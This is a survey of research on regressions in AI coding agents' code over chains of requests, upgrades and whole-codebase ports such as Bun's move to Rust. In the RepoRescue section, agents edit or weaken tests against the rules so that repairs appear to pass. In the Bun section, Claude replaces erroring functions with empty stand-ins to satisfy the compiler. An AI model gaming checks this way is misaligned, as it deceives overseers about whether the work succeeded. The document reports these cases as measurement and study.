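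The *normalized change* measures how far the code has come. Let *s* be the number of tests that pass at the start, *g* the number that pass on the newer version, and *n* the number that pass now:

- *a* = (*n* − *s*) ÷ (*g* − *s*) if *n* ≥ *s*
- *a* = (*n* − *s*) ÷ *s* if *n* < *s*

Suppose 80 tests pass at the start and 100 pass on the newer version. If 90 pass now, the agents have closed half the gap and *a* is 0.5. If only 60 pass, the number passing has fallen by a quarter and *a* is −0.25.

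*EvoScore* is a weighted average of the normalized change over all *k* rounds:

EvoScore = (γ·*a*₁ + γ²·*a*₂ + … + γᵏ·*a*ₖ) ÷ (γ + γ² + … + γᵏ)

When γ is 1, every round counts equally, and when it is larger, later rounds count more. For example, agents that score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 in three rounds have a plain average of 0.5, as do agents that score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. With γ = 2, the declining agents get 0.46 and the improving ones 0.63.

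Neither score reveals regressions, because both depend only on the total number of passing tests. An agent that fixes 15 tests and breaks 5 scores the same as one that fixes 10 and breaks none. Chen and colleagues therefore also report a *zero-regression rate*, the share of tasks in which no passing test fails in a later round. This rate was below 0.25 for most of the 20 models and above 0.5 for only two, both versions of Claude Opus.

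If the risk were the same in every round, a zero-regression rate of 0.25 over 20 rounds would mean a regression in about 6.7% of rounds. Weaker models used more rounds, so they also had more chances to break something.

The set-up probably made regressions more common than in ordinary work, because both agents were instructed not to run tests, so the editing agent could not discover a broken test before finishing its round. Current models would probably do better than those tested, since the benchmark appeared in March 2026 and each provider's newer models scored higher on it than its older ones.

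### The same task from two starting points

A poor result late in a sequence may only mean that the later tasks were harder. Pan and colleagues control for this in SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 sequences of three real changes each, drawn from 50 Python repositories. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, starting once from code with the developers' earlier patches and once from code with its own earlier edits. The request, the model and the hidden tests are the same both times.

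Five agent systems, each run with GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced 1,996 pairs of results. The agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer new tasks when they started from their own code. The gap was 14.0 points when all the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction.

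| State of the agent's own code at the start | Pairs | Change in new tasks solved (points) | New task solved and earlier tests pass, from developers' code | The same, from the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | −5.6 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails at least one earlier test | 1,349 | −7.6 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes every earlier test | 647 | −1.4 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The loss disappears or nearly disappears when the inherited code passes all the earlier tests. The 95% interval for the −1.4 points is −4.0 to +1.1, so a small loss on the new task remains possible. The useful comparison is within each row, because the last two rows contain different tasks and those in the last row were easier even when models started from the developers' code.

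Part of the 14.0 points comes from how Pan and colleagues score the agents. An agent that inherits a failing test has to repair it to get credit, even though nobody has told it about the failure. The 7.6-point loss on new tasks is better evidence that inherited faults interfere with later work.

Many of these inherited failures come from tests of behaviour that the agent was asked to add earlier and never delivered, so they are not regressions. In 28% of cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. Even the best set-up solved only 53% of the first tasks.

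In one project, an agent had to add a function that reads a patch from a string. Its code split the string into lines and lost the line endings, so the hidden tests failed. The next request was for the same ability in another part of the library. The agent found its earlier code, copied the faulty logic and failed again, but nothing had regressed because the feature had never worked.

Regressions are easier to isolate in the runs that start from the developers' code, because that code passes every earlier test. The published rates imply that in 7% to 14% of those runs, depending on the set-up, the agent solved the new task but broke a test from an earlier one. A benchmark that ran only the new task's tests would have counted those runs as successes.

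### Can code that passes its tests still cause trouble?

Pan and colleagues conclude that agents' code is about as good a starting point as the developers' once it passes the earlier tests. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* reports a less reassuring result. Its method, CodeThread, turns one benchmark task into two steps:

1. The researchers empty the functions that the task will later change, leaving their names and parameters. An agent rewrites them from a description.
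2. If the rewritten code passes all the existing tests and doesn't already solve the original task, the same model attempts that task twice, once on the agent's version and once on the developers' version.

Across four models and four benchmarks, the model solved fewer tasks on the agent's version in 12 of the 16 combinations. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. The average drop was 4.1 points for bug fixes and 8.2 points for refactorings.

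Standard measures of code complexity didn't explain the drops. Differences in how the two versions checked their inputs or handled errors predicted them better. For example, the developers' function might raise an error when a value is missing, while the agent's function substitutes `None` and continues. Both versions pass the existing tests, but the next task may depend on the error.

This predictor still leaves most failures unexplained. A language model acting as judge reviewed 262 tasks that the model had solved only on the developers' version and where the agent's version differed in more than style. The judge traced 21% of the failures to that difference.

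CodeThread tested older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and ran each attempt once. Its next task also changes exactly the functions that were rewritten, so small differences in behaviour are more likely to matter than in SWE-Maintain. The models may also have had an advantage on the developers' code because they could remember it from training.

Cuadron and Gupta made a similar comparison with 11 models, most of them newer, and required the agents' code to pass the hidden tests for every earlier request. The success rate on the next request was on average one point lower when starting from the agents' code than from the developers' code, with differences ranging from −3.6 to +0.8 points. So for current models, hidden faults that tests could have caught appear to matter much more than who wrote the code.

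### Twenty requests in BOBA-Bench

That comparison used BOBA-Bench, whose main experiment measures what happens when nobody checks the agent's work. It has 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python repositories. Many of the repositories are small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start.

Each request starts a new conversation, so the agent can work only from the code and its history, not from earlier conversations. After each request, a grader runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. The agent never receives the results, and the next request follows whether or not the last one succeeded.

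Ten models attempted every chain eight times. In this table, a chain has a regression if a passing test broke at any point, even if the agent repaired it later.

| Model | All tests pass at the end | No failure at any point | Chains with a regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
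| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

If the risk were equal at every request, these figures would mean a regression in about 1.3% of requests for Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.8% for Kimi K3. Among Anthropic's Opus models, the share of chains with at least one regression fell from 42.4% for the version released in May 2026 to 22.9% for the one released in September.

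Cuadron and Gupta emphasise that the agents complete 95% of individual requests but only 51% of chains. Most of that gap arises because the chance of a failure compounds over a chain. Twenty independent requests with a 95% success rate would all succeed 36% of the time, and on average the agents got through about 40% of chains without any failure. For each model, a constant failure rate of roughly 3% to 6% per request predicts the share of flawless chains to within three percentage points.

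The models still tended to fail in the same places. On the first attempt, all ten models completed 46 of the chains and none completed 44 others. If each model had failed at random at its own rate, each group would be expected to contain fewer than one chain. When two models failed on the same chain, their first failures came at the same request 45% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

Models also failed more often once something had broken, partly because the requests that followed a failure tended to be harder. To separate the effect of the earlier failure from that of the harder requests, the researchers gave three of the models the same next requests on the developers' code.

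| Model | Next request fails after an unnoticed failure | Same request fails on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% |

The gap for Claude Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the other two gaps are clear. The failures are in the new request's own tests, so they show that broken code makes new work harder, not that it causes more regressions.

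### What went wrong in the chains

A language model read the 4,787 failed requests from the first attempts and gave each one a likely cause.

| Cause | First failure in a chain | Later failures |
|---|---|---|
| Broke existing behaviour | 44.0% | 19.3% |
| Left out part of the request | 10.6% | 15.9% |
| Wrote the wrong logic | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Wrote code that the tested path never reaches | 5.4% | 7.7% |
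| Other mistakes by the agent | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| Possible fault in the test or request | 24.3% | 38.0% |
| No cause given | 1.6% | 3.6% |

These labels are rough, since two judge models agreed on the detailed label for only 55% of failures in an earlier check. A second model reran the cases with a suspected benchmark fault or no clear cause and attributed 795 of them, about 17% of all failures, to the tests. The agents' true success rates are therefore probably somewhat higher than published.

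The first judge counted 1,329 regressions. In 1,111, the agent broke hidden tests for an earlier request. In 126, it broke only tests that were in the original repository. In most of the rest, it broke no protected test, but the damage showed up in the new request's tests.

The agents could run the original tests but never saw the tests for their earlier requests, so the counts are consistent with visible tests protecting the behaviour they cover. The counts don't prove this, because later requests are also most likely to change the code for an agent's recent features, and the original test suites were small, with a median of 97 lines.

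A separate experiment varied only whether the tests for earlier requests were in the repository. Including them raised success on the next request by 4 to 5 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of this gain may have come from the tests revealing names and conventions that the next request assumed, rather than from preventing regressions.

Projects usually keep the tests added with each new feature. BOBA-Bench withholds them, so its range of 22.9% to 42.8% probably overstates the risk in a similar project that keeps such tests and runs them after every edit.

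### Two regressions in detail

The eighth request for cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs, asked for three decorators, markers written above a function. Each had to register the function as a command when used alone. GPT-5.6 Sol did this correctly.

The ninth request asked for the decorators to work together on one function. In a new conversation, the same model searched the project's history for behaviour it should preserve. It saw that the decorators were new and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It then rewrote two of them so that they no longer registered a command when used alone.

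The new feature worked and the visible application tests passed, but two hidden tests from the eighth request failed and kept failing for the rest of the chain. A visible test of a decorator used alone would have shown that the model's conclusion was wrong.

Outdated visible tests can also mislead an agent. In lkml, a library that reads and writes a data format, a colon had been removed from part of the output for an early request. The developers updated two old tests to match, but the benchmark hid those updates. Two requests later, Claude Fable 5 had to add an unrelated function. It ran the visible tests, saw the two old ones fail, and put the colon back to make them pass. That broke the hidden tests for two earlier requests.

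The model repaired this damage three requests later. The conflict came from the benchmark's design, but an outdated test in a real project could mislead an agent in the same way.

### Mistakes that stay in the code

Of the 12,401 tests that failed at some point in the chains, only 27% passed again at a later request, usually within one or two requests of failing.

Testing only the newest request would miss many of these mistakes when they happen. In 38.5% of first failures, every test for the new request passed but earlier behaviour broke. When a chain's first failure broke an earlier request, the most recent one it broke was typically three requests back.

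The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but these tests did little to reveal the problem. Requests submitted after a passing run still failed 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% overall.

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) found the same pattern when ten agents extended a single feature over 2 to 10 stages. In the stages after a failure, the agents did not notice the earlier error about 95% of the time. Their own tests rarely covered earlier stages.

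### What a failure message repairs

An agent that doesn't find a mistake by itself may still fix it if someone reports it. To measure this, Cuadron and Gupta ran the chains again. This time, whenever the code failed hidden tests for the requests so far, they sent the agent the latest request again, told it that verification had failed without identifying the problem, and gave it one chance to repair the code.

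The share of chains that ended with all tests passing rose for every model, by 1 to 22 percentage points, and the average rose from 51% to 59%. Claude Opus 5.5's share rose from 66.8% to 73.9%. With the message, models repaired 28% to 60% of newly failing tests by the next request, compared with 8% to 30% without it.

The share of chains with a regression also rose for every model, by 3 to 9 points, although only four of the ten increases were clearly larger than chance. The researchers attribute this to the repair starting in a new conversation, where the agent has to work out again how its code was meant to behave. Each repair is also another edit that could break something. More projects worked at the end of the trial, but more also had a temporary or lasting regression along the way.

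In a separate experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 continued the conversation in which they had made the mistake. Telling them which tests had failed was more effective than the bare message.

| What the agent received | Failed requests repaired, GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed requests repaired, Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| "Verification failed", once | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| The names of the failing tests, once | 46.4% | 46.8% |
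| "Verification failed", up to three times | 44.3% | 48.2% |
| "Verification failed", up to eight times | 53.9% | 58.7% |

Naming the tests once worked about as well as repeating the bare message three times. Continuous integration normally gives an agent this information, but only for behaviour the project's tests cover.

Many mistakes remain even when models get more detailed feedback. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) told 12 models which stated requirements their code had failed to meet. The models fixed only 15.4% of the failed stages within two corrective revisions. That figure isn't directly comparable with the repair rates in BOBA-Bench, because the tasks and feedback differ.

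A successful repair also helped later work. In the BOBA-Bench experiments, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair and 23% to 31% of the time after a failed one. Some of that gap may be because repairable mistakes occur in easier projects. Restarting the conversation without a message didn't help, so the benefit came from the information in the message.

The warning in these trials came from hidden tests, which were almost always right about whether the code passed them. A real project has no hidden tests like these, and model reviewers on this benchmark were right only about half the time, so the warning has to come from the project's own tests or from someone who tries the program.

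Occasional false alarms from a checker would do little harm. The researchers tested this on 100 chains with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra by randomly rejecting correct submissions. The agents usually changed something in response, but the code still passed about 98% of the time. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the share of chains completed by at most two points compared with a perfect checker. Rejecting half lowered it by 11 to 13 points, which removed most of the benefit of checking.

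## Upgrading or translating a whole codebase

Each BOBA-Bench request was for something new, so a reviewer first had to work out what it meant. Upgrading a program to a newer version of its language, or *porting* it (translating it into another language), can change far more code while requiring almost no new behaviour. Reviewers can therefore check nearly everything the new program does against the old one.

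That mostly removes the slowest part of differential testing, deciding whether each difference was intended. Most differences in ordinary pull requests are intended, but in a port almost every difference is a fault. If someone ported the invented billing project to Rust and the new version sent one invoice fewer, a reviewer would know something was wrong without reading an issue.

A larger edit still has more places for mistakes, and comparing the new program with the old one covers only the inputs somebody runs. The old program also has its own faults.

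### Repairing code that newer software broke

A library can stop working even if nobody edits it. Python 3.13, for example, removed the module `cgi`, so old code that imports it fails. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RepoRescue*, tested agents on 193 Python and 122 Java repositories with problems of this kind. They validated and graded each task in four steps:

1. They rebuilt the project's original environment and kept the project only if its own tests passed there.
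2. They moved the same code to Python 3.13 or Java 21 with current libraries, and kept it only if the tests now failed every time because of an incompatibility.
3. They gave an agent the failing project without describing the problem. The rules forbade editing tests, changing the listed library versions and installing packages.
4. They counted a repair as successful if no test failed and the number of passing tests was within 5% of the original.

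The first two steps are strict. Of 213 unmaintained Python projects, only 47 passed these checks and a manual screening to become tasks. The other 146 Python tasks come from active projects, each frozen just before a maintainer fixed a compatibility problem. The last step is slightly looser. The median Python project has 165 tests, so about eight of them could stop running without changing the verdict.

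The researchers then removed any edits to test files and ran the tests again. For two set-ups, they also repeated the Python tasks with test edits blocked from the start.

| Agent and model | Python, all edits kept | Python, test edits removed | Python, test edits blocked | Java, all edits kept | Java, test edits removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 51.8% | 49.7% | Not tested | 74.6% | 71.3% |
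| Claude Code, GLM-5 | 51.3% | 24.4% | 29.5% | 54.1% | 47.5% |
| Claude Code, Kimi K2.5 | 44.6% | 22.8% | 41.5% | 83.6% | 62.3% |

Claude Code also attempted the Python tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5. Across its four models, it repaired 36.8% to 51.3% of the projects when all its edits were kept, and 19.7% to 24.4% when its edits to tests were removed. Rule-based upgrade tools repaired only 14.5% of the Python projects and 2.5% of the Java ones.

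These models are older than the best ones of late 2026, and each setup ran once on each project. Codex and Claude Code are also different agent software, so the gap between their results may not come from the models.

### Why the agents edited tests

Between 38% and 53% of Claude Code's apparent Python successes depended on edited tests, compared with 4% of Codex's. Human maintainers edited tests in 9.9% of their compatibility fixes.

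These edits all broke the rules, but about 90% were plausible updates and not attempts to cheat. Some, for example, replaced calls to nose, an abandoned testing library. Old tests can use removed modules too, and then they fail for the same reason as the code they check. The other edits skipped tests or weakened their checks.

Banning test edits therefore changes the kind of repair an agent makes. In the library cerberus, both the source code and a test used the module `pkg_resources`. When Kimi could not edit the test, it wrote a small replacement module with the same name, and the old test ran unchanged. Such a repair could also help other old programs that use the module, but it leaves the project with an outdated interface.

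When Kimi could not edit the tests, it repaired the source in 24 of the 43 projects where it had previously relied on test edits.

The hardest repairs needed linked changes across the whole codebase. In flexx, a library for building user interfaces, an agent had to update the code that schedules background work, the network connection and the bridge between Python and JavaScript. One attempt broke the bridge, and another kept it but missed the scheduling code. Codex repaired all 14 projects in this hardest group, and no Claude Code set-up repaired more than two. But the researchers based their difficulty labels on successful repairs, so the group probably leaves out projects that every agent failed to repair.

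Agents also lost progress. In 30% of failed Python sessions, the agent either had a clean test run before failing or finished with at least 20% fewer passing tests than at its best point.

### What static typing revealed in Java

Java's compiler checks types before the program runs, so the researchers could separate the 52 projects that no longer compiled from the 70 that compiled but failed later. All three agents did better on the projects that didn't compile. Codex, for example, repaired 86.5% of them and 65.7% of the others. Compiler errors show where the code needs fixing, which may explain part of the gap, but the two groups contain different projects, so other differences between them could also contribute.

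The Java results also show that editing tests can do harm. In six projects, Codex repaired the source correctly but introduced errors into the tests, and removing its test edits made those projects succeed. A Java build normally compiles a project's test files together, so one bad edit can stop all the tests from running.

The Java and Python success rates are not directly comparable, because the researchers included a Java project only if it still failed after they updated its build settings.

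### Using the repaired libraries

Lin and colleagues also tried out the 34 unmaintained Python projects whose tests passed again. They installed each library in a clean environment, called its public functions in realistic ways and looked for faults near the repaired code.

| Result | Projects |
|---|---|
| No new fault found | 12 |
| Worked in realistic use, but the repair caused a regression | 5 |
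| Worked in realistic use, with a fault that the repair had not caused | 5 |
| Failed in an intended use | 7 |
| The patch was unnecessary or did not address the incompatibility | 5 |

The original tests missed all five regressions. One repair added a catch-all exception handler, much like the one in the billing file, and another stopped reporting an exception for failed URLs.

A library can pass its tests and still fail, as happened with PyCG, a tool that maps which Python functions call each other. At first, PyCG couldn't start because a module was missing. Once that was fixed, its 29 tests could pass, but it still crashed when another program called it in a certain way. The crash depended on when Python loaded one of its own modules, and none of the tests created those conditions.

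### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to port all of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript programs, from Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code. Zig programmers manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

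He kept the port as literal as possible, so that each Rust file matched a Zig file and a person could read the two side by side. Claude first wrote a guide to translating common Zig patterns and a list of how long each piece of data must stay in memory. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the rest at the same time.

The port went through several kinds of check:

- Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and looked for reasons it was wrong.
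- The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which Claude worked through in groups.
- Bun's existing tests ran on six combinations of operating system and processor.
- Sumner read much of the code himself and watched for recurring mistakes. When he found one, he usually changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

That last check mattered early on, when Sumner told Claude to make the code compile and Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. The compiler accepts stand-ins, so Sumner had to notice the problem and tighten the reviewers' instructions.

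Model reviewers did little better than guessing on BOBA-Bench, but this job suited them better because they could compare the new code with a Zig original instead of working out what a request meant. In one case, the new code compiled but freed memory while another library was still closing a connection that used it. A reviewer caught the fault.

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and run Bun from the outside, so the same tests worked on both versions. On Linux, 60,624 tests made about 1.39 million checks. 972 test files failed in the first full run, and two days later 23 were still failing. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six platforms with none deleted or skipped. He says the port cost about $165,000 and estimates that it would have taken three engineers a year.

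Finishing a rewrite in 11 days also leaves the original program little time to change. During a slow rewrite, developers add features to the old version and then have to copy them into the new one. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how this can turn a nine-month estimate into two years.

### Regressions in the Bun port

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions from the port and had fixed all of them. That is about one for every 28,000 lines of Zig, though it counts only the faults that people had found. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Here are four of them:

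| Zig version | Rust port | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Always ran the code inside an assertion | Skipped that code in release builds | Live reloading broke in some React projects |
| Ignored an odd final byte in some text | Stopped the program | Reading that text crashed Bun |
| Calculated the size of a storage block | Used a placeholder value of 64 | Some large projects hit a limit and crashed |
| Processed colour codes before inserting a name | Processed them afterwards | The package name `oxfmt` appeared as `oxfmtr` |

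The first one comes down to a single line, simplified here:

```
// Zig: adds the file in every build
assert(graph.insertStale(file) == expected);

// Rust: release builds leave out this whole line
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

The fault came from an assertion, a line that checks that something is true. This assertion also added a file to a list. Debug builds ran the line but the release version that users install did not, so tests on a debug build could not have found the fault.

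Claude Code, which runs on Bun, switched to Bun's Rust version on 17 June. Willison (2026), a programmer, confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy. Sumner says barely anyone noticed.

Bun (2026) released the port to all users as version 1.4.0 on 20 August. Bun's notes for the next version, 1.4.1, describe at least 15 fixes for regressions in 1.4.0. One regression made web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less stop too early, and another could make a download lose its last part.

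It is unclear from the notes whether the port caused these faults. Version 1.4.0 also changed how Bun manages memory, replaced its data-streaming code and added many features, so some of the regressions probably have other causes. Smaller releases cause regressions too. According to Bun's notes, version 1.4.2 fixed two that were introduced in 1.4.1.

### Rebuilding GitHub's Copilot agent

GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to Rust in stages. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) puts the new code at 800,000 lines. The work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). An interface called N-API let the old and new parts run together. GitHub used automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout.

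Working in stages makes a regression easier to trace, because fewer changes could have caused it. It also requires temporary code to connect the two languages, which is why Sumner preferred to replace everything at once. GitHub's stages were still large. If the 128 pull requests contained all the new code, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each, which is too much for a reviewer to check closely without help from tests.

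In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) questions headlines that credited the migration to one engineer and $120,000 of model use. Neither figure measures how well the new version preserved the old one's behaviour.

### Where the old program is a poor guide

A port can copy the old program's bugs. Bun's Rust version inherited a bug at the very end of one list. The bug had done no known harm in Zig because the list almost never filled up, but the placeholder value of 64 made the list much shorter in Rust, so real projects could reach the end.

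Some differences from the old version are improvements. Prisma, a database company, found that old Bun could stop answering database queries after a server had paused and resumed. Prisma traced this to Bun treating dead connections as live, which left new queries waiting forever without an error. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer saying the Rust version handled the same situation perfectly. Comparing the two versions would show this as a difference, and somebody would have to recognise it as a fix.

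Users may also depend on behaviour that developers consider wrong. Before version 1.4.1, Bun checked a website's security certificate against a name that the calling program could supply, instead of the name in the web address. Bun's developers considered this insecure and changed it, but a program that relied on the old behaviour now has to set the name another way. Comparing the two versions would reveal the change, but developers would still have to decide whether to make it.

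Performance is difficult to judge because measuring the old program doesn't establish what limit the new one should meet. Old Bun leaked about 3 MB of memory each time it packaged one test project, and nobody would want a port to reproduce that. Even an improvement can make a test fail. One test expected an error when Bun read a settings file with 25,000 nested levels, because the old version ran out of space. The Rust version used less space and read the file, so the test failed.

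In a concurrent program, where several tasks run at once, the order of events can vary between correct runs, so one recorded run of the old version is only one of several acceptable results. But sometimes the order matters. In Bun 1.4.1, a background worker could send its first message before signaling that it was ready. A program that waited for the signal before listening missed the message, and a popular library for the chat service Discord hung. The better oracle in this case was Node.js, the older JavaScript system that Bun aims to replace, and the Bun developers fixed the problem by matching its order.

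Where the original program has *undefined behaviour*, a translation has no correct result to copy. Undefined behaviour occurs when a program does something for which its language defines no outcome, such as writing past the end of a list with safety checks turned off. The result may depend on what is stored beside the list in memory. Bun's Zig version ran without those checks on macOS and Linux, while the Rust version stops if it tries to write past the end of a list. A crash in the new version may therefore come from a fault that went unnoticed in the old one, but users will still see it as a regression.

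### The ports that people publish

Sumner did not expect the port to work and set aside a week to test the idea. If it had failed, he could have deleted the code, and few people would have heard about it. Companies mostly write about the projects they finish, so their accounts can't show how often such projects fail. The writers may also have a product to sell, as Anthropic does with Claude and GitHub does with Copilot. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026), a similar account from GitHub's owner, Microsoft, describes moving another Copilot product from Python to Rust while customers were using it.

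*RepoRescue* avoids this problem because its researchers chose the projects before any agent tried them and reported the failures as well. Its best set-up restored only about half of the Python projects. This result isn't fairly comparable with Bun's, which had a newer model, an expert supervisor, a large budget and far more tests than most projects. Teams without those advantages will probably have a lower success rate than the published ports suggest.

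Microsoft aims to replace its C and C++ code by 2030, at a rate of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise millions of lines in months. He worries that company boards will put off work on old systems while they wait for such engineers to appear.

The Bun port added just over a million lines in 11 days, which already beats Microsoft's target by line count. But the public release came another 14 weeks after the merge. In that time, the team fixed regressions, completed 11 rounds of security review and began running automatically generated inputs through Bun's parsers around the clock. Some of the delay came from new features, so checking took less than the full 14 weeks.

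## Defect rates in real projects

Companies rarely write about ports that failed, but anyone can read the history of an open-source project, including the changes that went wrong. That history comes with no hidden tests, and nobody made each change a second time for comparison. Researchers instead count the traces that faults leave behind, mostly in four ways:

- A *potential breaking change* removes or alters part of a public interface.
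- A *revert* undoes an earlier change.
- A *follow-up fix* is a bug fix that soon follows a change and edits one of the same files.
- *SZZ*, named after its inventors Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, takes the lines that a bug fix repaired and finds the earlier change that last touched them.

The `find_user` edit could escape all four. It leaves the interface as it was, and if nobody notices the missing invoices, nobody reverts or repairs anything. Even a repair may not lead back to the edit. Suppose a programmer adds a helper to `billing.py` that catches the new exception and returns `None`, and has the billing code call it:

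```
# billing.py, the repair
-            user = find_user(customer.user_id)
+            user = find_user_or_none(customer.user_id)
```

If an agent's edit to `users.py` broke `billing.py` and the repair changed a line in `billing.py`, SZZ would attribute the bug to whoever last changed that line. A count of follow-up fixes would also miss the agent's role, because the repair and the edit have no file in common. Both methods are therefore weakest at finding damage in files the agent didn't touch.

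Most of the studies below use AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five coding agents (OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and a smaller number by people. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents were running on much older models than those of late 2026.

### Breaking interface changes

*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,798 Python pull requests by agents with 1,026 by people. The researchers split each pull request into file patches, the changes that one commit makes to one file. Their tool rebuilt the code before and after each patch and searched for 17 patterns, such as a removed function or a changed parameter. Two of the researchers each checked 94 of the flagged patches. One confirmed 90 and the other confirmed 88.

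| Task | Agents' patches with a potential breaking change | People's patches with one |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All five | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Ferdous and colleagues conclude that agents are safer than people at building new things and riskier at maintenance. Performance work, which they count as building, is an exception, because the agents' defect rate there is more than four times the people's. Agents still have a lower defect rate overall because most of their work is features and bug fixes, where their rates are low.

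People's pull requests also averaged about 36 file patches and agents' about five, so a few very large human changes could account for much of the 7.40%. Of whole pull requests, 11.3% of the agents' and 21.2% of the people's contained a potential breaking change, but size affects this comparison too, because a larger pull request has more chances to contain one.

A potential breaking change often breaks nothing. The tool flags changes even to functions that no other code uses, and it checks one patch at a time, so it can't detect whether the same pull request also updated every caller. Sometimes the task calls for a breaking change, such as removing an outdated function. The higher rates in refactoring and chores are more worrying, because people usually expect such work to preserve the program's behaviour. But renaming is a normal part of refactoring, and the study doesn't show how many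 renames left a caller using the old name.

### Reverts

A revert, which undoes a commit, shows at least that somebody wanted the change gone. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for signs of AI use. For each of three agents, they compared the revert rate of the agent's commits with that of other commits in the same projects.

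| Agent | Agent's commits later reverted | People's commits later reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

The differences are small in absolute terms. For Claude Code, the gap is five commits per thousand. Khosravani and Mockus suggest that OpenHands did worse because people often use it in brand-new projects, where they try things out and throw them away.

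That explanation points to a general weakness of the measure. People revert harmless experiments, and they often fix real faults with new code instead of reverting. Once other changes depend on a faulty one, undoing it may no longer be practical. Reverts therefore mainly capture faults that somebody noticed early and could remove cleanly.

At the company that set out to double its developers' output, He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026, AI use had raised the number of pull requests per developer to 1.8 times its earlier level and the number of reverts to 1.4 times. Reverts therefore grew more slowly than pull requests. The figures don't show whether the reverted changes were AI-written.

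### Follow-up fixes

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for bug fixes that followed merged pull requests in AIDev. A candidate fix had to merge into the same repository within 30 days and edit at least one of the same files, excluding files such as changelogs that change in nearly every pull request. They then used Claude Opus 4.8 to classify whether each candidate repaired something the earlier pull request had introduced. One of the researchers checked 60 of the pairs classified as repairs and found 54 to be correct.

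Of the agents' pull requests that the researchers could follow for the full 30 days, 22.9% had a candidate fix but only 4.5% had a verified one. Counting every later bug fix to the same file would therefore have overstated the defect rate about fivefold.

The researchers compared agent and human merges only over the period that both groups covered. In that period, 74 of 2,012 agent merges (3.68%) needed a verified fix, compared with 95 of 4,063 human merges (2.34%). Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.39. Half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week.

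This is the clearest result against agents in the field studies, but part of it may come from how AIDev is built. The researchers searched for fixes only among the pull requests in the dataset, which includes just a small selection of those written by people, with 1,402 from its Python projects. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) collected 220,612 closed pull requests from GitHub for 489 of the Python repositories, and the five agents had written only 9,428 of them. Their study covered a somewhat longer period, but that can't explain such a large difference.

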